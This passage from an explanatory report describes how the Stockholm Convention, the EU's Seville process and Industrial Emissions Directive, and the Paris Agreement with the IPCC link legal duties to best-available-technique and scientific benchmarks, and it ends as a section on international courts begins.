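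Stronger guidelines alone would not solve the problem, though, because governments only have to promote BAT at existing plants, not require it. Even a binding dioxin level would therefore change little at an old incinerator. The case for a firmer link between the guidelines and the legal duty is better for new incinerators, because governments already have to require BAT there and the guidelines contain a clear figure.

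For most of its history, the convention also had no body to examine complaints. The parties had discussed a compliance mechanism since their first Conference but did not agree on one until 2023.

### What the evaluations could measure

The parties evaluate the convention every six years. In the second evaluation, which covered 2017 to 2023, a committee concluded that the convention provides "an effective and dynamic framework" for regulating persistent organic pollutants (POPs). According to the Stockholm Convention's summary, concentrations of the originally listed chemicals in air and in people have declined or remain low. Concentrations of newly listed chemicals are beginning to decline too, although a few measurements are stable or rising.

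These results do not show whether the BAT guidelines work. The committee noted that some of the restrictions behind the decline were older than the convention. Falling levels of a banned pesticide are also not evidence about incinerators. To judge the guidelines, the committee would need to know how much dioxin each country's plants release, which techniques they use and how both have changed.

The first and second evaluations of the convention named the limited data from national reports and implementation plans as a major challenge. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that up to 95% of parties submitted a first plan, but fewer have sent updates. Several parties said the regular addition of new chemicals to the convention's list made it harder to keep their plans current. In 2025 the secretariat presented a revised strategy to persuade more governments to report.

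The next evaluation is due in 2029, according to Ohno (2026), and its evidence is meant to include information from the compliance procedure. By then, the new compliance committee will have had several years to find out which governments require BAT at new plants.

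## How do EU reference documents become limits on factories?

The Stockholm Convention asks governments only to consider its guidelines, but the European Union gives its technical documents far more force. Experts describe an industry's techniques and emissions in a reference document (BREF). National governments then vote on the part that identifies the best techniques, the BAT conclusions, which become a legal act. The authorities that issue permits must bring every factory's permit into line with these conclusions. The EU adopted this system in the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 and revised it in 2024. The directive covers more than 75,000 large installations and intensive livestock farms, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

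Reference documents existed before the 2010 directive, but the previous law only required authorities to take them into account, so two countries could read the same document and set very different limits for similar factories. The 2010 directive made the documents' conclusions binding. It also formalized the exchange of information behind the documents, as EU Monitor explains.

### The Seville process

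The Commission's Joint Research Centre runs a bureau in Seville that coordinates the writing of the reference documents, which is why the procedure is called the "Seville process". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012) sets out the rules for this process. For each industry, the Commission sets up a technical working group of experts from member states, industry, environmental organisations and the Commission. A standing forum representing the same groups nominates the experts, and European trade associations may coordinate the industry nominations. The bureau leads the working group, checks its information and writes the drafts.

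A review with one formal draft should follow this timetable:

| Step | What happens | Months from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Call for wishes | Members propose what to revise | 2 |
| First meeting | The group agrees on the scope and on the data it needs | 5 |
| Data deadline | Members submit information about plants | 11 |
| First draft | The bureau writes the revised text | 15–17 |
| Comments | Members respond to the draft | 17–20 |
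| Final meeting | The group settles the conclusions | 20–25 |
| Final draft | The bureau completes the text | 24–29 |

A new reference document, or a review that greatly widens the scope of an existing one, normally needs a second draft and should take 31 to 39 months.

The data must come from individual plants. Under the guidance, industry-wide averages are insufficient in most cases because they cannot show which technique produced which emissions. The group agrees on a questionnaire covering each plant's age, process, fuel, techniques and emissions. Each emission figure needs its averaging period and reference conditions, such as the oxygen content of the exhaust gas. Members must distinguish normal operation from start-ups, shutdowns and breakdowns, when emissions can be much higher. The bureau ignores questionnaires that are largely incomplete or full of errors, and it can visit plants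 to check the data.

### How a technique qualifies

The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines BAT much as the Stockholm Convention does, including the test of whether a technique is viable for the sector. The 2024 revision added that protecting the environment includes protecting human health and the climate. A technique can count as available even if nobody in the EU uses or makes it.

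The bureau starts with a list of candidate techniques, cheap and expensive, and describes each one without deciding whether it qualifies. It records how the technique works, what it achieves in real plants, what it costs, where it cannot be used and what other environmental harm it causes. In selective catalytic reduction, for example, an operator sprays ammonia into the exhaust gas, which then passes over a catalyst, and the nitrogen oxides turn into nitrogen and water. But some ammonia escapes unreacted, and an old power station may have no room for the catalyst. The group has to weigh the escaped ammonia against the cut in nitrogen oxides, and state the lack of room as a restriction on where the technique applies.

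Evidence from one plant anywhere in the world can be enough to show that a technique is BAT. If only one plant uses the technique, or only plants outside Europe do, the group must examine carefully whether it would work across the sector. A technique that nobody has yet used on an industrial scale goes into a separate chapter on emerging techniques.

Each conclusion names an environmental objective and the technique or combination of techniques that achieves it. An operator may use a technique that isn't listed if it protects the environment at least as well. The group can also rule a technique out. In 2013 the Commission's conclusions on chlorine production excluded the mercury process from BAT in all circumstances. OSPAR's governments had never made such an exclusion binding.

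### How the group derives an emission range

Most of a conclusion's legal effect comes from its BAT emission ranges. Each range is the span of emission levels that plants using the best techniques achieve in normal operation. Plants differ in age, size and raw materials, so the same technique gives different results. The group often sets one range for new plants and a less strict one for existing plants.

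The guidance is fairly strict about the lower end, which must reflect the best performance that any plant using BAT achieved. The group may reject that plant's result, but the reference document must then explain why. One good reason might be that the plant achieves very low dust emissions by using far more energy than the others. The guidance is looser about the upper end, which the group derives by "considering the range of performance" that plants achieve with BAT.

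Suppose six plants use the same kind of filter and emit 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 14 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. The lower end of the range is 2 unless the group can justify excluding the best plant. If the group concludes that the plant emitting 14 maintains its filter badly and so is not applying BAT, the upper end is 8. If it accepts that the plant merely has a difficult raw material, the upper end is 14, which makes the highest level that permits may normally allow 75% higher.

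Members who disagree with the result can record a "split view". They must support it with technical, environmental or economic evidence supplied by the end of the comment period on the draft. The reference document names those who hold the view. The guidance asks the group to seek consensus but does not require it, so a trade association or a government cannot block a conclusion by refusing to agree.

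### From expert text to legal act

When the experts finish, the forum gives a public opinion on the draft. The Commission then submits the BAT conclusions to a committee representing all the member states, which votes by qualified majority. This generally requires the support of at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Industry and environmental groups sit in the working group and the forum but have no vote in the committee. After a favourable vote, the Commission adopts the conclusions as a decision and publishes them in every official language. The rest of the reference document, which describes the industry and explains the choices, is not binding, though the International Court of Justice has used one such document as evidence.

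This procedure answers much of the objection that experts make the law, because a new edition changes nothing in a permit until governments have voted on it. However, it also makes updates slower, and countries can fight over the vote.

### From conclusions to a permit

Once the Commission publishes conclusions on an installation's main activity, the authority has four years to reconsider the permit, update it if necessary and ensure that the installation complies. New installations must comply from the start. The authority sets emission limits but may not prescribe a particular technology, so an operator may use a cheaper method that meets the limits.

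Under the 2010 rules, a limit was lawful if it kept emissions in normal operation at or below the upper end of the range. An authority could therefore set the limit at the upper end even for a plant that could emit much less. If local air or water still fails an EU quality standard, the authority must add measures that go beyond BAT.

Authorities can also grant a derogation, which allows a plant to emit more than the upper end of the range. They may do so only if an assessment shows that meeting the range would cost disproportionately more than the environmental benefit is worth. The high cost must also result from the plant's location, local environment or technical characteristics.

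A power station might have no space for a catalyst, and rebuilding it to fit one might cost €10 million a year but prevent only €2 million a year in pollution damage. The authority could grant a derogation because the cost is five times the benefit and results from the plant's layout. It could not grant one just because the owner had too much debt to finance an ordinary installation. The directive does not fix the ratio at which a cost becomes disproportionate, so authorities in different countries could treat identical plants differently. The 2024 revision therefore requires the Commission to adopt a standard method of assessment.

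The revised rules also require the authority to give its reasons in an annex to the permit and publish them online. The authority may not grant a derogation that could endanger an environmental quality standard, and it must reassess each derogation at least every four years. The limit may never exceed the maximum values that the directive sets for some kinds of plant, including large combustion plants.

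### Nitrogen oxides from a large coal plant

Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and contribute to smog and acid rain. The figures below apply to existing power stations that burn pulverised hard coal and have a heat input of at least 300 megawatts. They are in milligrams per normal cubic metre of exhaust gas at 6% oxygen.

| Benchmark | Level | Averaging period | Effect on permits |
|---|---|---|---|
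| 2006 reference document | 90–200 | Day | Authorities took it into account |
| Annex V of the 2010 directive | 200 | Month | No permit may allow more, even under a derogation |
| 2017 BAT conclusions | 65–150 | Year | Limits must keep emissions within the range |
| 2017 BAT conclusions | under 85–165 | Day | Limits must keep emissions within the range |

The EU's parliament and governments wrote a maximum into the directive itself, as a minimum standard for all such plants. It equals the laxest end of the range that the experts had published four years earlier, and for an existing plant it is still 200. The experts have since lowered the upper end of their range from 200 to 150 and the lower end from 90 to 65. The comparison is rough because the two ranges use different averaging periods, and a daily limit is harder to meet than a yearly limit of the same number, since an operator cannot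 make up for a bad day with lower emissions later in the year.

A plant with 2,000 megawatts of heat input that runs 6,000 hours a year releases about 15 billion cubic metres of exhaust gas. At the directive's maximum of 200 milligrams per cubic metre, it emits 3,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year. It emits 2,250 tonnes at 150 milligrams, the top of the 2017 range, and 975 tonnes at 65 milligrams, the bottom. The choice of a figure within the range can therefore change annual emissions by up to 1,275 tonnes, more than the 750 tonnes saved by moving from the directive's maximum to the top of the range.

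### The annulment of the 2017 conclusions

Countries that rely on coal opposed the 2017 conclusions. Eight states, including Germany and Poland, voted against them in committee that April. The states in favour represented just over 65% of the EU's population, barely enough to pass the conclusions.

Poland challenged the conclusions in the EU's General Court (case T-699/17), arguing among other things that the Commission had counted the votes under the wrong rule. The Lisbon Treaty had introduced the present voting thresholds but let any state request the older system of weighted votes until 31 March 2017. Poland made its request just before the deadline, but the committee voted four weeks after it, and the Commission applied the new thresholds. In January 2021 the court decided that a request made in time was enough, and it annulled the conclusions. It did not examine Poland's complaints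 about the emission levels.

The annulment could have left authorities without a basis for permits they had almost finished updating. The court avoided this by keeping the conclusions in effect for up to twelve months, so the deadline of August 2021 still stood. The Commission put the same conclusions to a new vote under the current rule and adopted them again in November 2021, with the levels for nitrogen oxides unchanged.

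The case shows a weakness of binding BAT conclusions that advisory guidelines do not have. Opponents have a reason to look for any procedural mistake, and a court can strike down years of technical work without finding an error in it.

### How far can limits lag behind practice?

The EU aims to review each reference document every eight years, and authorities then have four years to update permits. An existing factory's limits can therefore normally lag behind practice by up to about twelve years. For example, if a much better filter is proven just after the Commission publishes its conclusions, the next edition should include it eight years later, and the last permits should reflect it four years after that.

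Even this is slightly optimistic, because the group stops collecting data long before publication. Under the timetable above, 13 to 18 months pass between the data deadline and the final draft, and the opinion and vote follow. A technique that misses the deadline by a month could wait more than thirteen years, because the bureau accepts late information only in exceptional circumstances.

Actual reviews have taken longer than planned. The experts who revised the 2006 document on large combustion plants first met in October 2011 and last met in June 2015. The forum gave its opinion in October 2016, and the conclusions appeared in August 2017, almost six years after the first meeting and eleven years after the previous edition. Authorities then had four years to update permits, so some coal plants could operate until August 2021 under permits that reflected the 2006 document.

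Other industries waited about as long. Twelve years passed between editions of the document on chlorine production (2001 to 2013), and thirteen between editions of the one on waste incineration (2006 to 2019). Comparing these gaps with the eight-year target is a little unfair, since the target dates only from 2010 and the EU had to convert many old documents at once. An early count by EU Monitor found that the experts had updated 13 of the 31 documents under the new directive.

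Keeping to the eight-year cycle also depends on staffing. To review all 31 documents in that time, the bureau would have to finish about four a year. If each review took four years, about sixteen would be under way at once.

A long permit period is easier to justify than a slow review by the expert group, which benefits only operators who would rather not invest. Operators need time to design, order and install new equipment, and may be able to combine the work with a planned shutdown.

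### Who supplies the evidence?

The working group depends on the companies that its conclusions will bind, because they own the plants and the measuring instruments and know the costs. In its 2015 report *Smoke and Mirrors*, Greenpeace argued that the polluters had become their own regulators. It counted 352 members in the group that was revising the document on large combustion plants, and found that more than half worked for the companies concerned or their lobby groups, including some who sat in government delegations.

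The Commission's defence is largely in its own guidance. The group does not vote, so a majority of seats gives industry no formal control. The bureau must verify and analyse the data independently, and it can seek missing information elsewhere. Dissenters have to produce evidence, and only governments decide in the committee. EU lawmakers have also presented industry's involvement as an advantage. In the preamble to *Directive (EU) 2024/1785 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), they describe a system that closely involves industry experts in developing requirements everyone can agree on, and they expect it to help new industries grow.

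This defence is convincing about votes but weaker about information. A company with five plants can choose which to put forward for the questionnaire, and a small environmental organisation is unlikely to know about the one left out. Whoever writes most of the comments on a long draft also has more influence than someone who has eight weeks to read it alone. The rule for the lower end of the range offers some protection, because a single good plant is enough to set it. The upper end is more exposed, because each mediocre plant that the group accepts as using BAT can raise it. Until 2024 the upper end was the figure that mattered most in permits.

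The coal case is evidence that industry did not completely capture the process. Industry had a majority in the group, yet the conclusions were strict enough that eight governments opposed them and one sued. This does not show that the emission levels were as low as good plants could achieve.

The 2024 revision may make outside checks harder. Only the Commission and public officials who have signed a confidentiality agreement now receive commercially sensitive information in identifiable form. Everyone else receives it in anonymous form, with a narrow exception where anonymity would make the exchange ineffective. This keeps competitors from seeing each other's data, but an environmental group may be unable to tell which plant a high figure comes from. However, the European Chemicals Agency now takes part in the exchange, and lawmakers urged the Commission to encourage environmental and health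 groups to join and to provide adequate resources.

### What the 2024 revision changed

The revised directive entered into force on 4 August 2024, and member states had to put it into national law by 1 July 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Industrial Emissions Directive* (2024). Its most important change concerns the range within which authorities set limits. Lawmakers had concluded that authorities were choosing the laxest end without asking what a given plant could achieve, and that this discouraged companies willing to do better.

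An authority must now set the strictest limit that the installation can achieve by applying BAT. The operator has to assess the whole range and examine whether the plant can meet its strictest end. The operator of the coal plant, who could previously accept 150 milligrams without further explanation, must now show why the plant cannot reach 65. The plant may still get a limit of 150, for example because its boiler is an awkward shape, and the authority does not need a derogation for any limit within the range.

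The new rule will reach existing plants slowly. It applies when an authority updates a plant's permit, either because of BAT conclusions published since July 2026 or for certain other reasons, and in any case by 1 September 2036. Lawmakers chose this date to give the Commission time to revise the documents. So an old plant could keep a limit at the lax end of its range for twelve years after the EU rejected the practice.

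The revision also extends the benchmark to cover resource use as well as pollution. BAT conclusions will contain performance levels for water, energy, materials and waste where the data are good enough. Authorities must set binding ranges from these levels, with firm limits for water and indicative levels for the rest. The revision also creates a second kind of derogation, for plants where meeting the performance levels would cause significant environmental or economic harm because of their location or technical characteristics.

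The exchange of information on each document may now take no more than four years, and the forum must give its opinion within six months of the group's final meeting. The forum took sixteen months to give its opinion on the document for large combustion plants. The eight-year cycle remains an aim, and the directive sets no consequence for missing it. Priority goes to the documents that could do most for health and the environment.

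A new innovation centre called INCITE collects information on emerging techniques and assesses how far each has developed and how well it performs. The techniques must at least have been demonstrated successfully in realistic conditions. INCITE cannot make a technique binding, but the Commission must take its findings into account when planning and writing reference documents, which could help working groups notice new methods sooner.

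Operators also get more leeway to test new techniques and overhaul their plants. An authority may relax the normal limits for up to 30 months while a plant tests an emerging technique. It may give an operator six years to meet the levels associated with such a technique, and up to eight years to fundamentally change how a plant works or replace it. The eight-year allowance is double the usual period for updating permits and raises the longest normal lag from twelve years to sixteen. The EU accepts this delay so that, for example, a steelworks does not have to install an expensive filter on a furnace it is about to abandon.

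Finally, the directive now covers more activities. They include:

- factories that make at least 15,000 tonnes of battery cells a year;
- industrial mining of ores such as copper, lithium, nickel and iron;
- many more pig and poultry farms, which follow simpler operating rules and which authorities may register instead of giving each an individual permit.

For the most serious breaches by companies, the maximum fine must be at least 3% of the operator's annual EU turnover. People whose health suffers because of a breach can claim compensation.

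### Amendments since December 2025

On 10 December 2025, before member states had finished applying the revised directive, the European Commission proposed loosening parts of it. The proposal is the eighth in a series of "omnibus" laws meant to reduce paperwork. The revised directive requires operators to run an environmental management system, a set of internal goals and procedures for improving a plant. The Commission wants to drop the external audits of these systems and the inventories of hazardous chemicals, and to give operators until 2030 instead of 2027 to set up the systems. Operators would also no longer have to write plans for becoming climate-neutral by 2050.

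The proposal does not change the Seville process, and its explanatory memorandum lists no change to the rule on the strictest achievable limits. Two smaller changes affect emission limits. Burning hydrogen produces no carbon dioxide but more nitrogen oxides, so the Commission wants to exempt plants that burn gas with more than 20% hydrogen from certain limits, with safeguards. It also wants to give authorities more flexibility when they check plants that burn fuel in oxygen-enriched air, which makes carbon dioxide easier to capture. Lawmakers had not considered either technique when they set the limits. Correcting limits written into a directive requires a new law, which is the problem BAT conclusions were designed to avoid.

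The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 24 June 2026 (Κωστάκη, *Συμβούλιο ΕΕ*, Cyprus News Agency, 2026). The European Parliament's second plenary session that October covered the package, among other subjects (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Plenary round-up*, 2026).

The 2024 revision moved the rule on derogations to a different paragraph but left the old number in the article on public participation. In December 2025 the Council of the EU's *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025) set out a correction to make clear that the public's right to take part covers permits for which an authority proposes a derogation.

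The rules of the Seville process are changing too. The 2024 revision gave the Commission until 1 July 2026 to amend its 2012 guidance. The committee of member states approved a draft on 13 July, twelve days after the deadline, according to the European Commission's *BREF News* (2026).

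## What does the Paris Agreement tie to the best available science?

The Paris Agreement, a climate treaty that nearly every state adopted in December 2015, refers to the best available science at several points where governments decide what to do or review what they have done. It sets a shared goal, to hold global warming to well below 2°C and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, and lets each state choose its own contribution. It has no figure for each country comparable to the nitrogen oxide emissions of a well-run power station, which EU experts can work out from measurements at individual plants.

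### Four references to science

The *Paris Agreement*, adopted under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), contains references to the best available science that differ in legal force. Its preamble recognises the need for a response to climate change "on the basis of the best available scientific knowledge". Judges use the preamble, which creates no duty itself, to interpret the articles that create duties.

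Under Article 4(1), the parties "aim to" bring global emissions to a peak as soon as possible and then reduce them rapidly "in accordance with best available science". This is meant to balance the remaining emissions with removals by sinks such as forests sometime in the second half of the century. "Aim" makes this a shared objective, so one state's slow progress does not in itself breach the article. The article sets no percentages, so scientists' estimates can determine how fast emissions should fall.

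The wording on adaptation, meaning measures such as flood defences and drought-resistant crops, is softer. In Article 7(5), the parties acknowledge that the best available science should guide their action, along with traditional, indigenous and local knowledge where appropriate. For example, farmers who have lived through many droughts may know which crops survive in their valley, which a global climate model cannot show.

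Article 14(1) is the only one of the four that uses "shall". It requires the parties' assembly to assess collective progress periodically "in the light of equity and the best available science". This duty falls on the assembly, not on any single state.

None of these passages names a scientific body. They work like the open terms in German law, so new findings can change what they require without a vote. In practice, governments rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the International Court of Justice did the same in 2025.

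### The cycle of stocktakes and pledges

The Agreement uses a five-year cycle to keep its commitments up to date. Each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and submit a new one every five years. Under Article 4(3), each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the previous one and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition". The parties also assess their progress together in a "global stocktake" every five years, unless they decide otherwise, and its outcome must inform their next pledges. The first stocktake ended in 2023, before the pledges due in 2025, and the second should end in 2028, before those due in 2030.

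The IPCC completed its sixth assessment in March 2023. In the first global stocktake that December, governments used its figures to recognise that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting global emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, compared with 2019. They also concluded that they were "not yet collectively on track", as Foster recalls in *Implications for continued fossil fuel exploration, exploitation, export and consumption*. Each government then had to decide what this meant for its own pledge.

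Suppose a state had promised a 40% cut by 2030. A promise of 55% by 2035 would clearly be a progression. A promise of 41% would also be stricter, and the treaty sets no minimum step, but it would be hard to defend as the highest possible ambition. Foster explains that the International Court of Justice reads both progression and highest possible ambition as requirements. However, no institution under the Agreement can reject a pledge, and the compliance committee must work in a way that is "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

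The link between benchmark and duty is therefore much looser than in the EU, where an authority must bring a factory's permit into line with new BAT conclusions within four years. At the 2026 climate summit (COP31) in Antalya, Turkey, governments again failed even to agree on guidance about what features a pledge should have, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

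According to a draft from the same summit, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), 167 parties had communicated new pledges for the second round by 18 November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, and others still had not. If every government fully carried out its national plan, warming would reach about 2.6°C, compared with more than 4°C in some projections made before the Agreement. The pledge cycle does not explain the whole difference, since the cost of renewable energy also fell sharply over the same years.

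### How the IPCC assesses the literature

Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments are members. It does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau chooses the authors, who work as volunteers. Their three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and adaptation to them, and ways to cut emissions.

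IPCC authors read the published research on a question, judge how much evidence there is and how well it agrees, and state their confidence in each main finding. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. For the physical science volume of the sixth assessment, published in August 2021, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 works and addressed about 78,000 comments.

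Each volume begins with a short summary for policymakers. Governments approve it line by line and by consensus, in a meeting with the authors that lasts a week or more. The authors have to keep the wording consistent with the underlying chapters. Governments then accept the much longer full volume as a whole, without debating each line.

Line-by-line approval makes the findings hard to dispute afterwards. If a delegate disputes a finding in climate negotiations, others can point out that the delegate's own government approved it. The IPCC makes no policy recommendations, but its assessments give governments "a shared set of facts", as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* puts it.

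The drawback is that governments can remove what they find awkward from the summaries. In April 2014, delegates in Berlin cut figures that grouped countries' emissions by income out of the summary on cutting emissions. The figures stayed in the full volume, where fewer politicians would see them. The Seville process has a different weakness, which is that companies own much of the evidence. The IPCC's evidence is public, so governments have little influence over the findings themselves, but they have more over which findings the summary highlights and, as the present dispute shows, over when the volumes appear.

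### Gated references and a million tonnes of methane

The rules on reporting emissions use a gated reference, unlike the four open references. Article 13(7) requires each state to compile its greenhouse gas inventory with methods "accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and agreed upon by" the parties' assembly. The article refers to a series of documents that others keep up to date, but a new edition counts only after the parties adopt it.

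The detailed rules are in decision 18/CMA.1, UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). States must use the IPCC's 2006 inventory guidelines and any later version the parties agree on. The IPCC published a refinement in 2019, which states may choose to use. The IPCC is now preparing a report on methods for counting carbon dioxide removal, due in 2027, which states will have to use only if the parties agree to it.

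The decision has a similar rule for comparing gases. To add methane emissions to carbon dioxide emissions, officials multiply the tonnes of methane by its global warming potential, which gives a result in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Global warming potential is the heat that a tonne of a gas traps over a given period, usually 100 years, relative to a tonne of carbon dioxide. The IPCC revises this value for methane as scientists learn more about how long methane lasts in the air and how strongly each gas absorbs heat.

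The table shows what one million tonnes of methane becomes under successive reports. The last column follows the history in UNFCCC's *Common metrics*.

| IPCC assessment | 100-year value for methane | Carbon dioxide equivalent of one million tonnes | Use in national reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 1995 | 21 | 21 million tonnes | Developed countries used it until 2015 |
| Third, 2001 | 23 | 23 million tonnes | Parties never adopted it |
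| Fourth, 2007 | 25 | 25 million tonnes | Developed countries used it from 2015 |
| Fifth, 2013 | 28 | 28 million tonnes | All parties had to use it by the end of 2024 |
| Sixth, 2021 | 27.0, or 29.8 for methane from fossil fuels | 27.0 or 29.8 million tonnes | Parties have not adopted it |

A million tonnes of methane therefore counts for a third more today than it did before 2015. Developed countries began to use the 2007 value eight years later, and the 2013 value became compulsory for all parties after eleven years. In 2002, a year after the third assessment, the parties confirmed the 1995 values. In November 2021, three months after the new physical science volume was published, they again chose an older assessment, specifying which of the fifth assessment's values applied.

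Even using "the IPCC's value" involves choices. The fifth assessment has a value of 30 for methane from fossil fuels, because that methane adds new carbon dioxide to the air when it breaks down. The parties excluded this value, according to UNFCCC's *Common metrics to calculate the carbon dioxide equivalence of greenhouse gases* (2022), so a tonne of methane from a leaking gas pipe counts the same as a tonne from cattle. The same assessment gives 34 if one includes the effect of warming on the carbon cycle. The choice to compare gases over 100 years matters most. Methane traps most of its heat within the first two decades, so over 20 years the sixth assessment puts it at about 80 times carbon dioxide. Scientists can calculate a value for either period, but which period to use depends on whether a government cares more about warming in 2045 or in 2125.

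There is a good reason why revised scientific values do not apply automatically. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and one million tonnes of methane a year, and has promised to keep its total below 125 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. If a tonne of methane counts as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the total is 121 million tonnes and the country keeps its promise. If it counts as 28, the total is 128 million tonnes and the country breaks its promise, although its emissions are the same. Governments would be reluctant to promise numbers if a scientific revision could suddenly make them miss their targets. Inventories can also be compared only if all states calculate them in the same way.

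Automatic updates would work badly here, but requiring the parties to approve each update can delay it for years if there is no timetable. The parties usually decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up a new value. This time they have agreed to resume talks on the values in 2027, and they must consider by 2028 at the latest whether an update is needed.

### Can science determine a state's share?

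Article 4(1) links emission cuts to science, but science cannot settle how much each state must cut. Researchers can estimate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit before warming passes a given level. The sixth assessment put this carbon budget at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C, and at 400 billion for a two-in-three chance. The choice between the two depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Dividing the budget among states requires a judgement about fairness.

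Suppose a simplified world emits 10 billion tonnes a year and can emit only 100 billion more. A rich country has 10% of the population and 30% of emissions. A poor country has 30% of the population and 10% of emissions. If everyone has an equal claim, the rich country gets 10 billion tonnes and the poor one 30 billion. If each state keeps its present share of emissions, the rich country gets 30 billion and the poor one 10 billion. If the rich country cut its emissions in a straight line, it would have to reach zero in under seven years under the first rule and in twenty under the second. A rule that also counted past emissions might leave it with nothing.

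All of these rules are consistent with the same scientific finding, and the Agreement does not choose between them. It requires pledges to reflect states' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", a phrase that covers both past emissions and present wealth without fixing the weight of either. Le Moli writes in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement* that the judges of the International Court of Justice were divided over how much legal content the principle has.

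Those who want to hold governments to the science clauses can reasonably reply that a benchmark can exclude some answers without picking out one. If the rich country planned to keep its emissions constant for thirty years, it would use 90 of the 100 billion tonnes, more than any seriously defended rule would give it. The science can also be used to show that countries' claims are inconsistent. If the rich country relies on present shares and the poor one on equal shares per person, each claims 30 billion tonnes. Together they claim 60 billion, but either rule applied to both would give them 40 billion. The International Court of Justice accepted a version of this reply when it held that each pledge must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal.

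The reply works best against large emitters. A state responsible for 0.1% of the simplified world's emissions could double its own for thirty years and still use less than 1% of the budget. An objection to that pledge has to rest on fairness, the rule of progression or the state's capacity to do more. Showing that the rich and the poor country are in conflict also doesn't determine which of them should give way.

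Pollution experts avoid this difficulty because they base their ranges on what similar plants achieve, so they never have to divide a total. The Agreement's closest equivalent is "highest possible ambition", which concerns what a particular state can do. But states differ from each other far more than coal plants do, and no body has published a range of achievable cuts for each type of state.

### Will the seventh assessment be ready for 2028?

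The IPCC publishes a full assessment every five to seven years, whereas the stocktake takes place every five years. The IPCC's governments noticed the mismatch in 2017. They considered shortening the IPCC's cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for the stocktake (Bomzan 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The task group that studied the question could not agree on a recommendation.

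As a result, governments failed at six meetings in a row between 2024 and October 2026 to agree on when the three volumes of the seventh assessment should appear. At the last meeting, in Addis Ababa, they narrowed the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan lists.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
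| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the first volume would be ready by then. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three by April 2028, but the IPCC chair's paper described completion before June as no longer feasible. Options 1 and 4 would deliver the other two volumes before the climate summit (COP33) in late 2028, where ministers conclude the stocktake. Under option 3, ministers would have to conclude it without new IPCC volumes on impacts or on cutting emissions.

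Many developed countries, the least developed countries and the small island states want all the reports in 2028. Basu's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the opponents. They argue that authors and reviewers need more time and that a rushed schedule would shut out scientists from developing countries. The IPCC chose the authors only in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline gives them less than three years. India adds that the IPCC's work should not revolve around a single treaty process. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia defends stance on climate reports amid COP31 fight* (2026) quotes the Saudi delegation as saying it is "not seeking to delay climate science".

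Supporters of the earlier dates doubt this. Diana Acconcia, a senior EU climate official, accused some parties of undermining the science because they do not want to act on it. Canadian Affairs' *Fight over climate science intensifies at COP31* (2026) also reports that several negotiators said some countries fear new findings would expose the gap between their actions and what is needed. Outsiders cannot verify these motives. Limited capacity is a real problem, since a small ministry cannot easily review three long drafts at once. But the least developed countries and small islands, which have the fewest officials and scientists to spare, mostly prefer the faster timetable.

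The IPCC also nearly ran out of money, because the governments at Addis Ababa failed to agree on a budget. At a resumed online session they approved the 2027 budget early on 4 December 2026 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, said work could continue only "under very difficult conditions". Governments will now not agree on dates by the end of 2026. IPCC chair Jim Skea had warned that the volumes would be ready for the stocktake only if they did, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting reports.

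At the climate summit in Antalya, several countries wanted the main political decision to mention the dispute, but the parties left without adopting it after a conflict over fossil fuels, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

If the later volumes miss the stocktake, governments will have to rely for those subjects mainly on the sixth assessment, which covers research only up to 2021. Article 14 does not prevent them from using newer studies, since it refers to the best available science and not to the IPCC. But governments will not have approved those studies line by line, so a delegation that dislikes a result can contest it more easily. The methane value depends less on the new timetable, because the sixth assessment's figures have been available since 2021 and the parties could adopt them at any session.

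## How do international courts use these benchmarks?

No institution can reject a weak climate pledge, and the pollution treaties leave much to each government's judgement. When one state accuses another of doing too little, an international court may be the first outsider to compare the accused state's conduct with a benchmark. Judges seldom have the expertise to write a benchmark, so they rely on technical documents and scientific reports.

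Five rulings from 2003 to 2025 show how international courts use these benchmarks. Two settled disputes and bind the states that took part. The other three are advisory opinions, in which judges answer a legal question from an international body. These opinions are not binding, but governments and later courts usually treat them as authoritative.

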